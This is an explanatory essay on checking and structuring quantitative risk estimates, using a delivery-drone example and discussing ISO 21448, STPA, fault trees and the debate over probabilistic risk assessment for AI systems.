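Component failure rates are the easiest estimates to check because component failures are the most common events. If the camera fails on one flight in 1,000, then 10,000 flights should bring about ten failures. Seventeen or more failures, or four or fewer, would cast doubt on that rate, since each of these outcomes has only about a 3% chance if the rate is right. An operator with a million flights a year could make this check in four days, but it counts only the failures that somebody notices.

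The next step is to check what happens after a failure. Testers can switch off the camera in flight over empty ground and record whether the drone detects the failure, whether it climbs away and where it comes down. If the drone detects 90% of failures, as estimated, 200 staged failures should produce about 180 detections. A count of 170 or fewer would suggest that the true detection rate is lower. Testers can't stage an injury, so they have to estimate the chance that someone is underneath from counts of people on the ground.

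Incidents are the hardest to check because there are so few. If *n* independent flights pass without an injury, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the exact form used for road vehicles:

*n* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

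Here *A* is the highest acceptable rate and *α* is the chance of passing a system whose true rate is exactly *A*. With *α* at 5%, confirming the drone's 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ as an upper limit takes about 710,000 flights without an injury.

The drone would probably fail this test even if the estimate were exactly right. At the estimated rate, 710,000 flights would injure three people on average, and the chance of injuring nobody is only 5%. A drone ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. The test requires the most trials for the systems expected to be safest. An agent that is supposed to cause harm on no more than one task in 100 needs only about 300 harmless tasks to pass.

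Operators can more easily discover that the estimate is badly wrong. It predicts 4.2 injuries in a year of a million flights. A year with nine or more injuries would have a 3% chance if the estimate were right, and a year with none would have a 1.5% chance. Either would be a good reason to look for a mistake. (The operator has to know the number of flights, which incident records often omit.)

Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test after it fails. Suppose the drone injures someone during the 710,000 flights, and the operator then decides to continue to 1.12 million flights and allow one injury. That test would have been valid if planned from the start, but with the change made partway through, a drone exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The test flights must also resemble real use. If the same drone flew only over farmland, it would have about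 a 65% chance of completing 710,000 flights without an injury, so passing would be almost no evidence about the danger over the town.

Testing the steps separately can reduce the number of test flights needed. Suppose the camera fails ten times in 10,000 flights, and 112 of 30,000 simulated failures injure someone. The failure probability is then below 0.00184 and the conditional injury probability below 0.0045, each with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying these limits puts the risk of injury from camera failures below 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, with at least 95% confidence. Showing the same limit with test flights alone would take about 360,000 flights without an injury.

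The saving depends on the simulator, because the confidence level doesn't account for simulated people behaving differently from real ones. The calculation also doesn't test the nominal term. Confirming 5 × 10⁻⁷ directly would take six million injury-free flights. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including this one, and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

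### Which inputs could change the decision

An operator who can't confirm every number can still find out which ones matter. Suppose the operator will fly only if the risk is below one injury in 100,000 flights, or 100 per ten million. The original estimate is 42 injuries per ten million flights. The table shows how that estimate changes when one input is changed at a time.

| Input | Assumed value | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
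|---|---|---|---|
| Camera failure probability | 0.001 | 9 | 377 |
| Injury probability after a failure over the town | 0.02 | 12 | 342 |
| Injury probability with no failure | 0.0000005 | 38 | 87 |
| Injury probability after a failure over the depot | 0.001 | 39 | 72 |
| Injury probability after a failure over farmland | 0.0001 | 42 | 47 |

Only the first two inputs can change the decision, so the operator should spend the testing budget on them and can leave the farmland figure as a rough guess. The margin for error is smaller than the tenfold range suggests, because the decision changes if the camera fails 2.6 times as often as assumed or if failures over the town are 2.7 times as dangerous as assumed.

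Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of combined errors. If the depot figure and the figure for flights with no failure were both ten times too low, the total would be 117, although neither error alone would reach the limit. The check also leaves out any scenario that isn't in the table. Including the worn cable described earlier, which disabled the camera and the radio link together, would add 100 injuries per ten million flights to the estimate and stop the operator from flying.

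### Harm with every component working

Harm can occur even when every component works as specified. A delivery drone might catch a washing line because its designers specified a camera that can detect people and trees but not thin cords. A customer might reach for the parcel before the rotors stop.

The risk formula includes this harm in the nominal term *q*₀, but that term is hard to estimate because testers measure it only in the situations they thought to include. If no test garden had a washing line, the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ leaves out every accident involving one.

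The international standard ISO 21448 addresses this gap for road vehicles. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) summarises as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning weaknesses in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. A triggering condition is a situation that exposes such a weakness. For example, if a car's radar is poor at judging height, a metal sign above the road may make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

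Under the standard, developers set a limit on the remaining risk, search for insufficiencies and their triggers, and change the design where necessary. They then test known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for instance by running a fleet for a long time. After release, they must monitor whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate. In the standard's example of emergency braking, needless braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. This is a strict limit, because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision.

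Analysts can treat a triggering condition much like a failure scenario. They split the nominal term into known triggers and a remainder:

*q*₀ = Σ *tⱼ hⱼ* + *q*_rest

Here *tⱼ* is the probability of meeting trigger *j* on a flight with no failure, *hⱼ* is the probability of injury if that happens, and *q*_rest is the probability of an injury with none of the listed triggers. Suppose the drone descends close to a washing line on one flight in 500, and one such descent in 2,000 injures someone. This adds 10⁻⁶ to the nominal risk, tripling it. But if the original estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ came from real gardens, it may already include injuries involving washing lines, and the analyst must subtract those from *q*_rest to avoid counting them twice.

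### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Critics of failure-based analysis argue that individual components are the wrong basic unit. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that an emphasis on failing parts misses failures that emerge from the whole system, and points to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as one way to study them. In STPA, the analyst maps which parts of a system, including people, control which others. For each command, the analyst asks whether giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon could cause harm.

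Suppose the drone's person detector has to report every two seconds, its landing controller has to act on the latest report, and both do so. A child running at four metres per second can still cover eight metres between reports and end up under a drone that has just received an all-clear. Checking each component for failures would miss this hazard. An analyst using STPA would ask when the command to descend becomes dangerous, and would so find the gap between reports.

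Once someone has found the gap, the analyst can estimate how often children run under landing drones and add the scenario to the nominal term, so the reply to the critics succeeds to that extent. STPA doesn't supply a probability, so an analyst who wants a risk estimate needs both methods. The two already overlap in practice. According to Adee's thesis on highly automated driving, ISO 21448 refers to traditional failure-based methods, and the German paper *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to look for triggering conditions. Guidance from Germany's car industry, VDA (2025), describes both kinds of method.

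The reply is weaker for causes that nobody has found yet. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) says that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock, 2026) reviews 95 papers and similarly finds it unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failure scenarios of AI-driven systems in factories.

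The frequency of misuse can also depend on the estimate itself. If an operator publishes that its drones land safely beside people, more people may stand beside them. Someone who wants to bring a drone down will look for a trigger that works, even if it was rare in past records. The analyst can still describe the scenario, but a probability taken from past flights may no longer apply.

### One tree for failures and triggering conditions

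Fault trees can combine the two kinds of cause. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through its causes, using an "and" gate where several causes must occur together and an "or" gate where any one is enough. Engineers can also build a small tree for each component and connect the trees, which lets them reuse a component's tree in another design.

*Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) adds "deficiencies" to these trees. A deficiency is a weakness combined with the condition that triggers it. It can enter the tree just as a failure can, so a collision may result from two failures, two deficiencies or one of each.

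Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, tried the method on a small rover that brakes automatically. The rover measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and combines the results. Zeller looked for the smallest combinations of failures and deficiencies that could cause a collision or a needless stop, which showed where protection was missing.

Invented figures for a similar rover illustrate how much the deficiencies can matter. Suppose the camera and the ultrasonic sensor each fail in one encounter with a pedestrian in 1,000, and the rover hits someone only if both miss the person. If only failures cause misses and they are independent, both miss the person once in a million encounters. Now suppose the network also misses 1% of pedestrians because it does badly in the dark, and the ultrasonic sensor misses 2% because thick coats absorb sound.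 The probability of a double miss rises to about 0.00023, or 230 times as high.

Even that figure depends on the two deficiencies being independent. Darkness and thick coats are both more common in winter, so the true probability would be higher, as it was for the two detectors in the rain.

Zeller did not calculate probabilities for the real rover. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller's 2023 presentation of the case, states that no approach was yet available for quantifying deficiencies and suggests Bayesian networks as a possible method.

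Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, uses that approach. The thesis converts a fault tree for failed object detection into a Bayesian network that includes triggering conditions, and reports posterior probabilities of 45.76% for adverse weather and 58.72% for an obstructed view. These appear to be the chances that each condition was present when detection failed. They can total more than 100% because both conditions can occur at once.

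A risk estimate needs the opposite probability, the chance that detection fails in bad weather. Calculating it requires knowing how common bad weather is. If the weather were bad 40% of the time, a figure of 45.76% would mean that bad weather made detection failures only slightly more likely. If it were bad 5% of the time, the same figure would make detection in bad weather one of the first things to fix.

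### Failures nobody has listed

When the list omits a failure, the estimate treats flights with that failure as nominal and assigns them the injury probability of a healthy drone, *q*₀. The error is *p*(*q* − *q*₀), where *p* is the probability of the missing failure and *q* is the probability of injury when that failure happens. Since failures usually make a drone more dangerous, an incomplete list usually makes the total too low.

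Maintenance records can give some idea of how many kinds of failure a list leaves out. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by taking the share of recorded failures whose kind appears only once. If four failures in a log of 40 are each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 10%. The method can't count kinds of failure that are never logged, such as a frozen picture that nobody notices.

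Suppose failures of all kinds occur on one flight in 1,000, and a tenth of them are of unlisted kinds. If the unlisted failures are as harmful as the average camera failure, they add about four injuries per ten million flights. If one in ten of them injures someone, they add 100 injuries. The log helps estimate how often unlisted failures occur, but not how harmful they are.

Analysts often try to compensate by choosing cautious inputs. Tripling each of three factors makes their product 27 times too high. Caution can also distort comparisons between scenarios, because people tend to add the largest margins where they know least. A poorly understood failure may then look more dangerous than a common one that injures more people.

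A single method can contain both biases. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for assessing general-purpose AI systems. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the framework keeps the highest well-justified estimate, which pushes the result up. But its summary reports the highest risk level of any scenario without adding the scenarios together, which pushes the result down. Ten separate scenarios of equal severity, each with a chance of one in 3,000, have a combined chance of about one in 300, but the summary would show the level for one in 3,000.

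There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Analysts can make them easier to see by using their best estimate for each listed scenario and stating the allowance for unlisted ones separately. A reader who thinks the allowance is too small can then raise it without redoing the rest of the analysis.

### The dispute over numbers

Nuclear engineers had this argument in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first systematic use of probabilities to assess reactor accidents. Critics attacked its data and its treatment of uncertainty. An independent review then found that the study had understated its margins of error, and in January 1979 the commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

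Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of large pipes, but the study had found that smaller leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. Its ranking of causes therefore proved useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt. One accident is weak evidence for a ranking, but the commission later made probabilistic assessment a central part of reactor regulation.

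Supporters of similar assessments for AI expect the same kind of benefit. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to break a path to harm into steps, such as whether a capability exists, whether someone misuses it and whether the misuse causes harm. The assessors assign each scenario to a broad likelihood band and record their reasons. The bands range from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors treat that figure as partial evidence for one step and adjust it for how closely the test resembles real misuse.

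Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues defend quantification in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a December 2025 paper from the research organisation SaferAI. They argue that scenarios can't support decisions about trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk. They also point out that a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities measures a source of risk, not how much harm to expect.

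Khlaaf mainly objects to methods borrowed from hardware. A hardware failure rate describes random events, such as radiation damaging a circuit, whereas software fails systematically. If two parts of a program can change the same value at the wrong moment, every copy has the flaw until someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that measuring random failures is infeasible for software and distracts from the design problems that cause harm. Machine learning makes this even harder, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

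The operational profile partly answers this objection, since even a systematic flaw causes failures only as often as the situations that expose it arise. The resulting rate still depends on what the analyst counts as a failure. In Dai's other case study, perception failures, mainly undetected and misclassified objects, contribute 46.06 failures per billion hours to the risk of a collision, or about one every 22 million hours. The object detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed about a third of the people in its images, so Dai's rate can't include every missed object.

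Wisakanto and colleagues agree with Khlaaf that analysts can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that the average time between failures is not enough to assess one. Khlaaf recommends assessing the likelihood and severity of hazards at the level of the whole system, for a stated use and stated operating conditions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a numerical estimate has value when no record of failures supports it.

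A drone's operator can check a risk estimate by counting camera failures over a few days and staging hundreds of blind descents, so a wrong input may be found quickly. Nobody can make comparable checks on the probability that a general-purpose model will contribute to a worldwide catastrophe. Even if assessors place the probability of each of three steps in the correct tenfold range, the product can lie anywhere within a thousandfold range. The assessors' written reasons help reviewers find the step they disagree about, but don't narrow that range.

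The framework's website, PRA for AI, acknowledges several of these limits, including subjective probabilities, unforeseen risks and examples that may anchor the assessors' thinking. It also warns that AI may advance faster than assessors can work, so some assessments could quickly go out of date.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable. A drone operator could likewise forbid any descent over people without a working camera, whatever the estimated risk. Touzet and colleagues warn that it is hard to guarantee that an opaque AI model will meet such requirements. The operator could enforce the rule with a simple switch outside the model, but would then need to add the switch to the list of components that can fail.
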